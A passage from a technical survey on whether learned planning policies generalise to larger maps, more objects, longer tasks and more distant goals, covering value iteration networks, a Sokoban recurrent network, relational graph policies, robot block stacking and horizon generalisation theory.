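MVProp's routes were also the shortest possible at every size. The 64×64 maps have four times the area of the 32×32 ones, so MVProp's perfect score on them shows real extrapolation. The VIN's 4 per cent is weaker evidence of a failure to transfer, because the network had hardly learned the task at 32×32. VProp's wide intervals are consistent with the explanation about walls. VProp can represent walls in either way, so some training runs may have learned the version that scales and others the version that doesn't, although Nardelli and colleagues do not report checking this.

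A second set of experiments added moving obstacles. In some maps they moved at random, in others they fell like an avalanche, and in others up to six opponents chased the agent. The agent had to replan at every step, which made training slow, so Nardelli and colleagues trained only on 8×8 maps. MVProp still generalised to 32×32 maps and did much better there than the VIN.

These are the strongest results for simple-to-complex transfer among the map-planning networks in this section, but they are weaker evidence about long horizons. With scattered blocks and diagonal moves, the shortest route across a 64×64 map is usually not much longer than the map is wide. A maze of the same size can require a route many times longer, and the number of repetitions must increase with it. Nardelli and colleagues name the computation this requires as the main obstacle to using their networks on harder tasks.

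### Success by path length on maps of one size

There are two ways to carry information further without adding repetitions. One is to plan on a coarser copy of the map first and use the result to guide the detailed plan. Using a half-resolution copy on 28×28 maps, Tamar and colleagues reduced the number of repetitions, K, from 36 to 16, and success rose from 97 to 98.1 per cent.

The other way is to use larger filters. A 3×3 filter moves information by one square per repetition, a 5×5 filter by two and an 11×11 filter by five. Lee and colleagues found that the VIN became less accurate with filters larger than 5×5. Their gated path planning network (GPPN) uses an LSTM update in place of the VIN's step that takes the maximum, which makes training more stable. With five repetitions in 15×15 mazes, the GPPN found the shortest route from 66 per cent of positions using 3×3 filters and from 93 per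 cent using 11×11 filters.

Lee and colleagues also trained both networks on 28×28 mazes, where the GPPN succeeded from 98.9 per cent of positions and the VIN from 93.2 per cent. They conclude that a planning network does not need the structure of value iteration. But they tested the networks on mazes of the same size as the training mazes. Most of the routes were also probably short, because the generator removed each wall with a probability that varied from 0 to 1 between mazes, which opened many short cuts, and because the test counted routes from every position, including those near the goal.

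Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, followed a similar set-up but reported results separately by path length. They trained by imitation on 25,000 mazes and tested on 5,000 others of the same size. The agent could go forward or turn left or right, and turns count towards the path length. These are the success rates for 25×25 mazes, where each layer is one repetition:

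| Network | Layers | Paths of 1–60 moves | Paths of 60–130 moves | Paths of 130–230 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| VIN | 90 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPPN | 30 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.02% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

The 30-layer VIN's success rate falls from near-perfect to near-zero as paths get longer, even though the maze stays the same size. An average over all paths could hide this drop if the test contained few long ones. The stricter measure, which counts only attempts that take the shortest route, also falls, from 93.9 per cent on the shortest paths to 38.3 per cent on the middle group and 2.3 per cent on the longest.

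The limit on repetitions explains much of the fall. With 5×5 filters, 30 layers carry information at most 60 squares, and success drops for paths longer than 60 moves. Some of these paths still lead to goals within 60 squares, because a turn uses a move without covering distance. This may be one reason the VIN solves about half of the middle group.

However, the limit cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling the number of layers to 60 doubles the reach to 120 squares but did not improve the success rate for the middle group. At depths from 90 to 300 layers, the VIN could no longer solve even the short paths. In the 15×15 mazes, the same failure occurred at 80 layers.

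### Why extra depth made training collapse

A network learns by passing an error signal backwards through its layers. Each layer multiplies the signal, so in a deep network it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Wang and colleagues suggest that this problem affects very deep VINs. They also counted which internal actions the VIN selected when it took the maximum. At 300 layers it always selected the same one, so the planning module was no longer comparing alternatives.

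The usual remedy is to add skip connections, which let information bypass some of the layers. With skip connections alone, a 60-layer network solved 17.5 per cent of the longest paths, but performance still collapsed at 300 layers. Wang and colleagues' highway VIN adds two components. During training, some layers follow randomly chosen actions instead of the best one, which spreads the error signal across more of the map. A gate then compares the resulting estimate with that of an ordinary update and keeps the higher one, so a bad random choice cannot lower the estimates. With 300 layers, this network solved 90 per cent of the longest paths.

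The GPPN also trains successfully at 300 layers, at least for short paths. On long paths, however, the additional layers reduced its success rate from 2.8 per cent to almost nothing. Success on long paths therefore depends on what the network repeats, as well as on being able to train many repetitions. This weakens Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the structure of value iteration is unnecessary, which seems to hold for short paths but not for long ones.

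### The 5,000-layer network

In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) went much further by changing two parts of the VIN. First, their network, DT-VIN, calculates separate transition weights for each square from the 3×3 patch of map around it, so it can represent a wall as blocking movement, as MVProp does. This increases the number of learned weights only from 36 to 324. The weights for each square also have to add up to 1. Without that constraint, the error signal grew out of control and the network failed on every task.

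Second, they changed which layers get direct feedback during training. If the shortest path in an example has l steps, information from the goal cannot reach the start before layer l. Training therefore scores the network's answer at regular intervals from layer l onwards, as well as at the final layer. Examples with short paths give the early layers direct feedback, so the error signal doesn't have to pass back through thousands of layers to reach them. Scoring every layer regardless of path length gave worse results than scoring only the last.

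The effect of the repetition limit is easier to see in DT-VIN than in the VIN, because adding layers doesn't harm its training as it does the VIN's. In 35×35 mazes, 300 layers worked much better than 100 on paths of 200 steps, and 600 worked much better than 300 on paths of 300 steps.

The largest mazes were 100×100, with shortest paths of up to 1,800 steps. With 5,000 layers, DT-VIN solved 99.98 per cent of paths up to 600 steps, 99.6 per cent of those from 600 to 1,200 and 88.7 per cent of those from 1,200 to 1,800. The older networks did best at 600 layers. The GPPN solved 76 per cent of paths up to 600 steps, the highway VIN 69 per cent and the VIN 45 per cent, and none solved any longer paths.

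Success rates by path length can be compared only within one paper. In the 5,000-layer experiments, the agent can move in any of the four directions without turning first, and the VIN's success rate falls to zero on paths longer than 30 steps in 15×15 mazes. In the highway experiments, VINs with 20 to 60 layers solved at least 63 per cent of paths of 60 to 100 moves. Lee and colleagues had already noticed that the VIN does unusually well when the agent has to turn, but could not explain why.

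### Which of these networks passed a size test?

| Network | Training method | Training maps | Test maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | Imitation | 8×8, 16×16, 28×28 | Same size |
| VIN | Reinforcement learning | 8×8, 16×16 | Same size |
| MVProp, fixed obstacles | Reinforcement learning | Apparently 32×32 | Up to 64×64 |
| MVProp, moving obstacles | Reinforcement learning | 8×8 | Up to 32×32 |
| GPPN | Imitation | 15×15, 28×28 | Same size |
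| Highway VIN | Imitation | 15×15, 25×25 | Same size |
| DT-VIN | Imitation | 15×15, 25×25, 35×35, 100×100 | Same size |

DT-VIN, the network that plans by far the longest routes, had a separate training set of 25,000 mazes for each size. The published results do not include a test of training at 35×35 and then solving 100×100 mazes with more repetitions, although the design allows it. The training method might help, because it rewards the network for keeping the right answer in the layers after the information has arrived. However, the method requires the length of the shortest path for every training example. Wang and colleagues suggest that in general reinforcement learning the agent could estimate this length during training.

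All of these networks also receive information about the whole map, unlike the agents with a 7×7 view in the previous section. Even in ViZDoom, a three-dimensional environment based on the video game *Doom*, the network receives a first-person image for each direction at every position in the maze. It uses these images to predict a floor plan before it starts planning, so it does not have to explore the maze to find the goal. In these 15×15 mazes, the highway VIN solved 97 per cent of the longest paths and the VIN solved 69 per cent.

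A different approach is to teach the network the individual steps of a search algorithm. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, recorded how breadth-first search explores a maze outwards from the start until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. Their network learned to predict each stage of this search from the one before it, and only then the action. It succeeded every time in mazes with new layouts, while a network that learned only from the same expert's actions always failed. This is also imitation, and the result is for new layouts rather than larger mazes. It suggests that expert actions alone may not be enough for a network to learn how the expert found them.

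### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In the networks above, the designers or the training data supplied the planning algorithm. The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no built-in planning algorithm and no expert to imitate. It learns Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the first section, by reinforcement learning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version of it on 900,000 levels, each 10×10 including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets.

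The network's core has three convolutional layers with an LSTM memory at every square. It runs these layers three times per move, for nine layers of computation, and carries the memory over to the next move. It also calculates the average and maximum of its activations over the whole level and feeds them back in, so information can cross the level quickly. All of these operations work on a grid of any size.

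But the final part, which chooses the move, needs a flattened list of fixed length, like the whole-map networks in the first section. With 32 numbers per square, a 10×10 level gives a list of 3,200 numbers and a 13×17 level gives 7,072.

Taufeeque and colleagues got round this with probes. A probe is a simple model, here a linear one, that learns to predict a particular fact from a network's internal state. One of theirs predicts which way the agent will next move from a given square. Its input is the 192 numbers stored in memory at that square across all three layers. It applies the same weights to every square, so it can work on a level of any size. They replaced the final part of the network with probes, which let them run the core on larger levels without retraining it.

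The core could then solve levels well beyond its training range, including a 13×17 level from another collection, which has 221 squares, more than twice as many as a training level. The original final part could not process a level this large because of the shape of one layer, so its failure there would not have been evidence about the rest of the network.

### Evidence for an internal plan

Solving a larger level does not prove that the network plans ahead, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a plan in its memory. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and they require that a simple probe can predict those actions from the network's internal state and that changing the state changes the actions accordingly. The second requirement matters because a network can contain information that it never uses.

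The best evidence came from a probe that predicts which way a box will move from each square. It was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. The researchers then edited the network's memory just enough to make the probe predict a different direction, and the box went that way in 49 per cent of cases on average. The edits seemed less likely to work when they would have left a box stuck, for example against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82 per cent.

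The probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but using it to edit the memory changed the agent's behaviour in only 7 per cent of cases. The plan therefore seems to be mainly about where the boxes should go. Bush and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using simple hand-made levels and changing one key step of the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish this from search, in which a program generates several plans, estimates how good each is and chooses the best. The network sometimes started with one plan and later changed it, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned each a value. They have low confidence in this negative result because the network might search in a way that their probes could not detect.

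### More computation without more layers

A VIN must act after K repetitions, whereas the DRC can keep working on its plan from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether extra planning time helps the DRC by showing it the same starting position several times before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps, or 54 more layers of computation, raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. The predicted box movements also became more accurate and reached further ahead. The benefit was largest on levels with long solutions and began to shrink after about 16 thinking steps.

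In some levels, the extra thinking steps kept the network from pushing the first box onto a target too early, which can make the rest of the level unsolvable. Without them, the network pushed the box about four steps too soon.

The network had also learned by itself to gain time. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle before pushing any boxes, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. To check that the walking was a way of waiting, the researchers added an action that does nothing and penalised it less than a move. The network then replaced more of its circling moves with this action, while the total number of steps it spent circling or waiting stayed the same.

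This could matter on larger levels, where plans are likely to be longer. Taufeeque and colleagues allowed 1,000 moves on those levels, compared with 120 on the 10×10 ones, so the network had far more time to work out a long solution and carry it out.

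## Can a policy trained on few objects or short tasks handle more?

The networks in the previous section receive a level as a grid, with a set of numbers for each square. A relational policy receives a list of objects and the relations between them, so a larger level means a longer list. Such policies have handled some of the largest increases in level size between training and testing in this literature. One trained on levels with up to 20 blocks solved all 90 test levels, which had up to 488 blocks. Results on robot arms are more modest. An arm trained to build towers of one height could add one more block without further training, but its success rate dropped considerably beyond that.

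### How a graph neural network reads a tower of blocks

Most relational policies are graph neural networks. A graph neural network keeps a vector for each object and updates these vectors in rounds, during which related objects exchange messages. In a planning problem, the relations are given as a list of facts. For example, the fact on(A, B) means that block A is on block B, and "on" is its predicate, or type of relation.

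Take a tower of three blocks, with A on B and B on C. To keep the arithmetic short, each block has a single number, which starts at 0, and the message rule is hand-written:

1. For every fact on(x, y), block y receives a message equal to x's number plus 1.
2. Each block replaces its number with the largest message it received, or with 0 if it received none.

In the first round, on(A, B) gives B the message 0 + 1 = 1, and on(B, C) gives C the message 0 + 1 = 1. A receives no message. By the second round, B's number is 1, so C receives 1 + 1 = 2.

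| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each block's number now equals the count of blocks above it, which is how many the policy must remove before moving that block. The rule applies to one fact at a time, so putting a fourth block D on top only adds the fact on(D, A), and the same rule works on 4 blocks or 400. However, information travels only one link per round, so the bottom block of a 40-block tower needs 39 rounds to reach the right number. After 30 rounds, its number would still be 30.

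In a real network, training finds the rule. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, used 64 numbers per object and 30 rounds. For a fact p(o₁, …, oₘ), the message to the j-th object is

mⱼ = [ MLP_p( f(o₁), …, f(oₘ) ) ]ⱼ

and each object then updates its vector:

f(o) ← MLP_U( f(o), agg(all messages to o) )

Each MLP is a small ordinary neural network. Each predicate has its own MLP, which processes every fact that uses that predicate, and all objects share MLP_U. The function agg combines any number of messages into one vector, for example by taking the largest value in each position. The number of weights therefore depends on the number of predicates, not the number of objects. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) says this is why graph networks are the common choice when the number of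 objects varies.

The policy's output must also work for any number of objects. A fixed list of actions won't work, because a level with five blocks has no action "put block 9 on block 4". The policy of Ståhlberg and colleagues scores possible next states instead. It compares each object's vector before and after the move, adds up the results over all objects, and turns the total into a score. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, however many next states there are. The policy receives the goal as extra facts, marked as facts that must become true.

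### Ten planning domains

In planning, a domain is a family of levels with the same predicates and actions. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of ten domains, using only levels small enough to list every reachable state. Each update started from a random state in a random training level and looked one move ahead. Following the policy for several consecutive moves, as reinforcement learning usually does, made the results worse.

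The table gives the share of test levels that each policy solved within 10,000 steps. The stochastic policy samples each move according to its probability, while the deterministic policy takes the most probable move that doesn't lead to a state it has already visited.

| Domain | Training levels | Test levels | Stochastic | Deterministic, no revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% | 100% |
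| Blocks, several towers | 4–7 blocks | Up to 20 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper (carry balls to another room) | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% | 100% |
| Miconic (operate a lift) | Up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | Up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 100% | 100% |
| Visitall (visit cells of a grid) | 3×3, 4×2 and smaller | 4×4 to 10×10 | 96% | 100% |
| Delivery (carry packages across a grid) | Smaller levels | Up to 9×9, 4 packages | 96% | 100% |
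| Reward (collect items among obstacles) | 3–10 cells wide | 15–25 cells wide | 47% | 80% |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | Up to 4 nuts, 6 spanners | Up to 12 nuts, 24 spanners | 68% | 68% |
| Grid (find keys, open doors) | Smaller levels | Up to 9×7, 3 locks, 5 keys | 43% | 79% |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | Smaller levels | Up to 4 cities, 6 packages | 0% | 36% |

Each domain has only 14 to 30 test levels, so a single level changes the result by 3 to 7 percentage points. Even so, results in six of the ten domains are at or near 100 per cent, and the test levels are much larger than the training levels. The largest Visitall test grid has 100 cells, compared with 9 in the largest training grid.

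On the 16 single-tower Blocks test levels for which a planner could compute the shortest solution, the policy's solutions were just as short. This surprised Ståhlberg and colleagues because finding the shortest solution in Blocks is NP-hard, so no compact rule is likely to find it every time.

### How a stochastic policy gets out of a loop

These policies take the complete state as input and have no memory of their own, so a deterministic policy without a rule against revisiting states always makes the same move in the same state. If it returns to a state, it repeats every move it has made since the last visit and loops until it reaches the step limit.

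A stochastic policy can leave such a loop by chance. If it has a 5 per cent chance of leaving on each lap, its chance of still being inside after 100 laps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. But leaving by chance takes time. In Visitall, the stochastic policy's solutions were seven times as long as the shortest ones, while the deterministic policy's were only 8 per cent longer than the shortest.

The list of visited states gives the deterministic policy a memory within the episode. The test is still zero-shot under the definition from Kirk and colleagues, but part of the score is due to the list. Ståhlberg and colleagues also trained a version that samples one next state per update instead of considering all of them. In Logistics, this version solved 14 per cent of test levels as a stochastic policy and 77 per cent with the ban on revisits. However, its solutions with the ban were 77 times as long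 as the shortest ones on the 15 levels where they could be compared. The policy seems to have moved through new states until it reached the goal by chance.

The ban can also hurt performance. In Reward, the same version solved 87 per cent of levels as a stochastic policy and 40 per cent with the ban. This may be because an agent on a grid can walk into a pocket whose only exits lead to states it has already visited.

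### Why four domains failed

Ståhlberg and colleagues argue that the failures in the last four rows of the table have little to do with reinforcement learning. One cause is that a graph network of this kind can compute only properties expressible in C₂, a fragment of first-order logic with counting and only two variables. In Logistics, the policy must compute whether the vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city, which takes three variables, one each for the package, the vehicle and the city.

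A second cause is the training objective. Compact rules can solve every level of Logistics and Grid, but finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in both. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each step pushes the policy towards the shortest solutions, which no compact rule can produce at every size.

To test this account, the researchers changed the inputs and the objective in Logistics but kept the same basic learning method. They added a fact for whether each package is in the right city, and success with the ban on revisits rose from 36 to 91 per cent. They then trained the policy to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without entering a cycle, instead of minimising the number of steps. Success rose to 100 per cent, with solutions only 11 per cent longer than the shortest. They expected the same changes to work in Grid but had not yet succeeded there, because their generator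 produced too many unsolvable or trivial levels.

In Reward, the limit is the number of message rounds. With 30 rounds, the network cannot measure distances over 30 steps, and the nearest item in a large test grid may be further away. Value iteration networks have the same problem when the route has more steps than the network has iterations.

Spanner fits the argument less well. The agent can move along a corridor in only one direction, so it cannot go back for a spanner it leaves behind, and the level may become unsolvable. C₂ is enough to recognise such dead ends, but the policy failed on levels with more nuts or spanners than in training. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that training did not sample enough dead ends. The failure came from learning, because when they replaced the learned value estimates with exact ones, which is feasible only for small training levels, the resulting policy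 solved every test level.

### From 20 blocks to 488

In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to the much larger levels of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They trained relational policies by reinforcement learning on small levels and tested them on levels that often had 10 to 20 times as many objects.

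The main addition is a short search before each decision. Starting from the current state, the program explores possible moves and keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that was not true in any state found earlier. The network scores the states kept, and the agent moves to the best one, which may be many moves away. To pick up and deliver n packages, the network then has to get exactly 2n decisions right, whatever the size of the grid, although larger grids still require more moves.

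With 488 blocks there are 237,656 possible facts of the form on(x, y), so even this search becomes slow. The faster version ignores most of the detail when it checks whether a fact is new. For instance, it checks whether block 7 has already stood on any block, rather than on block 3 in particular. This makes the number of states to explore proportional to the number of objects. Facts that appear in the goal keep their full detail.

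The table shows how many of the 90 test levels per domain each method solved. LAMA is a well-established planner that needs no training but searches for a solution to each level from scratch.

| Domain | Policy choosing single moves | Policy with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76 | 90 | 57 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Satellite | 51 | 88 | 90 |
| Rovers | 27 | 67 | 78 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 13 | 44 |
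| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All ten domains (900 levels) | 519 | 668 | 586 |

The comparison somewhat favours the policy with search, which had an hour per level, as LAMA did, while the policy choosing single moves had 15 minutes. Aichmüller and colleagues also ran their five best checkpoints on the test levels and reported the best result, which tends to inflate a score. But this selection is unlikely to explain a lead of 82 levels over LAMA, or a perfect score in Blocksworld, where LAMA solved only 3 of the 30 hardest levels.

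In separate experiments on Logistics and Grid, which were among the earlier failures, the policy with search solved every test level without the hand-written fact about cities. Because the search handles the intermediate moves, the network no longer has to compute some of the properties that lie outside C₂. In Spanner, even the policy without search solved all 90 levels, which supports the view that training caused the earlier failure there.

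Sokoban and Floortile remain unsolved for these policies. In Floortile, a robot can easily get into a dead end, and Aichmüller and colleagues report that failed attempts seldom yield useful training examples. The network itself seems capable of more. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network to imitate a planner's shortest solutions, and it solved about 37 per cent of the competition's Floortile levels, compared with 17 per cent for the planner LAMA-first.

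Müller and colleagues also found that a small change to the training objective can determine how far a policy scales. Their networks predict how many steps remain after each action. In one version, training corrected only the prediction for the planner's action. These predictions were accurate, but the network gave almost the same number to all the alternatives, so it often chose at random. The other version added a penalty whenever an alternative looked as good as the planner's action.

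The researchers measured scaling by increasing the size of the test levels until the success rate fell below 30 per cent or the size reached a limit, which was 100 in most domains. In Blocksworld, the version without the penalty reached size 5 and the version with it reached size 54. In Ferry, where a boat carries cars between locations, they reached sizes 30 and 100 respectively. Both versions used the same network and the same example solutions.

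### Stacking blocks with a robot arm

For a robot, a move such as "put A on B" is itself a long series of small movements, any of which can go wrong. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Li, Jabri and colleagues trained a simulated Fetch arm to stack 5-centimetre cubes. For each cube, the network received a target position and 15 numbers covering the cube's current position, orientation and motion.

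In each of three rounds, every block sends a message to every other block. The network learns how much weight the receiver gives to each message, without being told which blocks are related. It applies the same functions to every pair, so it accepts any number of blocks, although the computation grows with the square of that number.

In the training curriculum, the arm first moved one block to a target, then two, and then built towers that grew from two blocks to six, one block at a time, as it mastered each height. Both the graph network and the curriculum were necessary. An ordinary network failed to stack six blocks even with the curriculum, and the graph network failed when training started with six blocks or with a random number from one to six.

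| Method | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, three rounds of messages | 93% | 84% | 75% |
| Graph network, one round | 90% | 77% | 40% |
| Earlier method with human demonstrations | 91% | 50% | 32% |

These success rates are for tower heights that the arm had practised. Li and colleagues then tested policies on taller towers without further training. A policy that learned to stack N blocks could also stack N + 1, but its performance dropped significantly with two or more extra blocks.

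Policies were also tested on building two or three separate towers, which the arm had never done. With at least two more blocks than in training, they did better on this task than on a single tower. Nine blocks in three towers are more objects than the arm had ever handled, but each tower is only three blocks high. Height was therefore more of a problem than the number of objects, and Li and colleagues suggest that tall towers are harder to keep stable. In the failures they recorded, blocks fell off the table, towers collapsed too late to rebuild, or the gripper hovered back and forth when the next block lay close to the base.

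The policies could also build pyramids, where a block may rest on two others. The policy trained on towers of four blocks did better on pyramids of five and six blocks than the policy trained on towers of six, perhaps because the latter had become too specialised in placing one block directly above another.

### From short tasks to LIBERO-Long

LIBERO-Long, the suite of multi-step table-top tasks from the first section, tests task length rather than the number of objects. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) used it to test a general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. The model looks at camera images, reasons in text and gives the next position for the gripper, and a conventional controller moves the arm there. It was trained by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of 1 for a completed task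 and 0 otherwise.

For the first 148 updates, the model practised only the three suites of shorter tasks. Its success rate on LIBERO-Long, which it had not practised, rose from 0.4 to 39.0 per cent. Tang and colleagues then added the long tasks to the training set, and after another 77 updates the success rate was 53.2 per cent.

The last figure is an imperfect target-trained baseline, because the model also had more practice on the short tasks during those 77 updates. Its average on them rose from about 72 to 81 per cent, so some of the 14-point gain on the long tasks may come from better basic skills. With practice on short tasks alone, the model reached almost three quarters of the final score.

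The transfer also made the later training possible, because that training compares eight attempts at the same task, and the policy learns nothing if all eight fail. At a success rate of 0.4 per cent, only about one group in thirty would contain a success.

Even after the model was trained on the long tasks, 33 per cent of its LIBERO-Long episodes ended because its context was full. The context is the text and images the model can process at once, and it holds every image and line of reasoning from the episode. The episodes that ended this way made up more than two thirds of the failures, although a model that is already failing at the task will also tend to fill its context.

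Transfer to long tasks was much weaker outside LIBERO. On the RoboLab-120 benchmark, training on LIBERO alone raised the success rate from 5.2 to 28.6 per cent on simple tasks but only from 1.2 to 3.5 per cent on complex ones. Tang and colleagues also tested a version trained further on two tasks from another benchmark, RoboDojo. It succeeded in 21 of 540 episodes on the full benchmark, including 15 on the two tasks used in training. It ran out of context in 370 episodes.

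### Did someone supply the hard part?

Relational policies may scale because a person has already chosen the right objects and relations. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Jiang and Luo (2019) present a system that learns logical rules instead of network weights. They wrote the code that turns each state into facts about which block is on which and which blocks are on top. After training with four blocks, the system learned to build a single column by moving a free block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. This rule doesn't depend on the total number of blocks, so it applies just as well to seven.

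The system's returns were close to the best possible at every size. When taking a column apart, it scored 0.937 with four blocks and 0.868 with seven, where perfect play earns 0.940 and 0.880. An ordinary network scored 0.940 with four blocks and −0.980 with five, six or seven, which means it never finished. But this network always started from the same column in training, and it failed almost as badly when Jiang and Luo swapped the top two of the four blocks. It had memorised a sequence of moves, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

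Two other points support the objection. Researchers worked out what the network was missing and supplied the extra fact that raised the Logistics result to 91 per cent. The planning policies also need a model of the domain that lists the possible next states, which Ståhlberg and colleagues name as a limitation of their approach.

However, a good description of objects and relations is not enough. In the robot experiments, the ordinary network could not stack six blocks, even though it had the same block positions, targets and curriculum as the graph network. In the imitation experiments, both versions received the same facts, but one failed beyond five blocks while the other reached 54. In Sokoban, the relational policies failed despite having a complete list of objects and relations, while the network in the previous section learned to solve larger levels without one.

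The LIBERO-Long result shows more directly that a policy can transfer from short to long tasks without hand-written objects and relations. The model had only camera images and a written instruction, with no list of objects, set of predicates or model of what each action does. Its extensive earlier training on text and images probably taught it to recognise objects and break an instruction into steps, but it scored only 0.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, so this knowledge was not enough to control the arm. Its score after reinforcement learning, 39 per cent, is still far below the near-perfect scores of the best planning policies.

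## Can a policy trained on nearby goals reach distant ones?

The robot model in the previous section was trained on short table-top tasks and then completed 39 per cent of longer ones. Agents that travel face a similar test when they are trained on goals a few metres away and then given much more distant ones. In theory, a policy can reach goals at any distance if it has mastered short trips everywhere and responds to a distant goal as it would to a nearer point on the route. Trained networks meet these conditions only partly, and they usually succeed less often as the distance grows.

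Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, named this ability horizon generalisation and proved that it is possible.

### Distance measured in steps

The theory measures the distance from state s to goal g by the temporal distance d(s, g), the number of steps the best policy takes to get from s to g. In the 5×5 maze from the first section, the top-row squares on either side of the wall are two squares apart, but the route between them takes 10 moves.

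Temporal distance can differ between the two directions. A robot might drop off a ledge in one step and need twelve to walk back up a ramp. It always obeys the triangle inequality, however:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The fastest route to a goal g cannot take longer than the fastest route to g through a waypoint w. This is the triangle inequality. A quasimetric is any function that obeys it, is zero from a state to itself and is positive between different states. An ordinary metric must also be the same in both directions.

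When actions have random outcomes, the number of steps varies between attempts. Myers and colleagues therefore use a quasimetric called the successor distance:

d(s, g) = min_π log [ p_π(g | g) / p_π(g | s) ], with p_π(g | s) = Σₜ γᵗ P_π(sₜ = g | s₀ = s)

Here p_π(g | s) adds up the probabilities of being at g at each future step, with later steps counting for less. If nothing is random and the best route takes k steps, then p_π(g | s) = γᵏ p_π(g | g), and the distance is k log(1/γ), which is the number of steps multiplied by a constant.

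A quasimetric policy always takes the action that minimises d(s, a, g), the distance to the goal when the agent starts with action a.

### Planning invariance

Suppose a planner chooses a waypoint w on a shortest route, so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g). A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether its input is the final goal or the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Some policies do no better when a planner divides a long trip into stages. Myers and colleagues prove that a quasimetric policy can always have this property, although it may have to break ties between equally good actions consistently.

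Planning invariance does not make a policy good. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant, because it ignores the goal altogether.

### The proof by doubling

The main theorem is that if a quasimetric policy is optimal for every pair of states closer than some distance c, it is optimal for every pair. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance within which the policy is known to be optimal.

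For example, an agent starts at square 0 of a corridor of 80 squares, numbered 0 to 79. Its policy has mastered every trip shorter than 10 squares, so c = 10.

1. If the goal is at square 18, the halfway point is square 9, which is within the mastered range. The policy steps right to reach square 9, so by planning invariance it also steps right to reach square 18. The same argument applies after each step until the goal is less than 10 squares away. The policy is therefore optimal for all trips shorter than 20.
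2. If the goal is at square 36, the halfway point is square 18, which step 1 covers. The policy is optimal for all trips shorter than 40.
3. If the goal is at square 72, the halfway point is square 36, which step 2 covers. The policy is optimal for all trips shorter than 80, which is the whole corridor.

After n doublings the range is c × 2ⁿ, so seven doublings would be enough for a corridor of 1,000 squares.

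A policy without planning invariance is not guaranteed to reach distant goals, even if it reaches every nearby one. For example, a policy could walk towards every goal closer than 10 squares and away from all others. If it were trained only on the closer goals, it would reach every goal in training but none that were 10 or more squares away.

### Short trips must work everywhere

The first step of the proof assumes the policy can already make short trips correctly from every state. If training left out squares 40 to 49, the policy might walk correctly from square 0 to square 39, but the theorem would not cover what it does next.

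The theorem therefore covers new pairs of familiar states, as when a robot that has practised short trips all over a building has to cross it. It doesn't cover the unfamiliar states that a policy trained in an 8×8 maze would meet in a 16×16 one. The next section covers goals in regions that weren't part of training.

The triangle inequality alone does not ensure that a policy can reach distant goals either. Suppose a network estimates distances in the corridor correctly up to 10 and gives 10 for all longer distances. These estimates form a quasimetric, and they produce the right action for every goal closer than 10 squares. But if the goal is 40 squares away, the squares to the left and right of the agent both have an estimate of 10, so the estimates do not indicate which way to move.

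Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the policy with the true successor distance. A trained network has only an estimate, so training must also keep the network from underestimating long distances. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) describes one method, quasimetric RL (QRL), which limits the distance between consecutive states to one step while pushing other states apart. In the corridor, the largest distances that satisfy this limit and the triangle inequality are the true ones.

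### When each doubling loses some success

Real policies fail on some short trips, and their distance estimates contain errors. Myers and colleagues model this with η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps each time the distance doubles. The table shows the effect of η on a policy that always reaches goals 10 metres away.

| η | 20 m | 40 m | 80 m | 160 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
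| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

They also define a policy's reach, which adds up its success rate over all distances, in units of the mastered distance:

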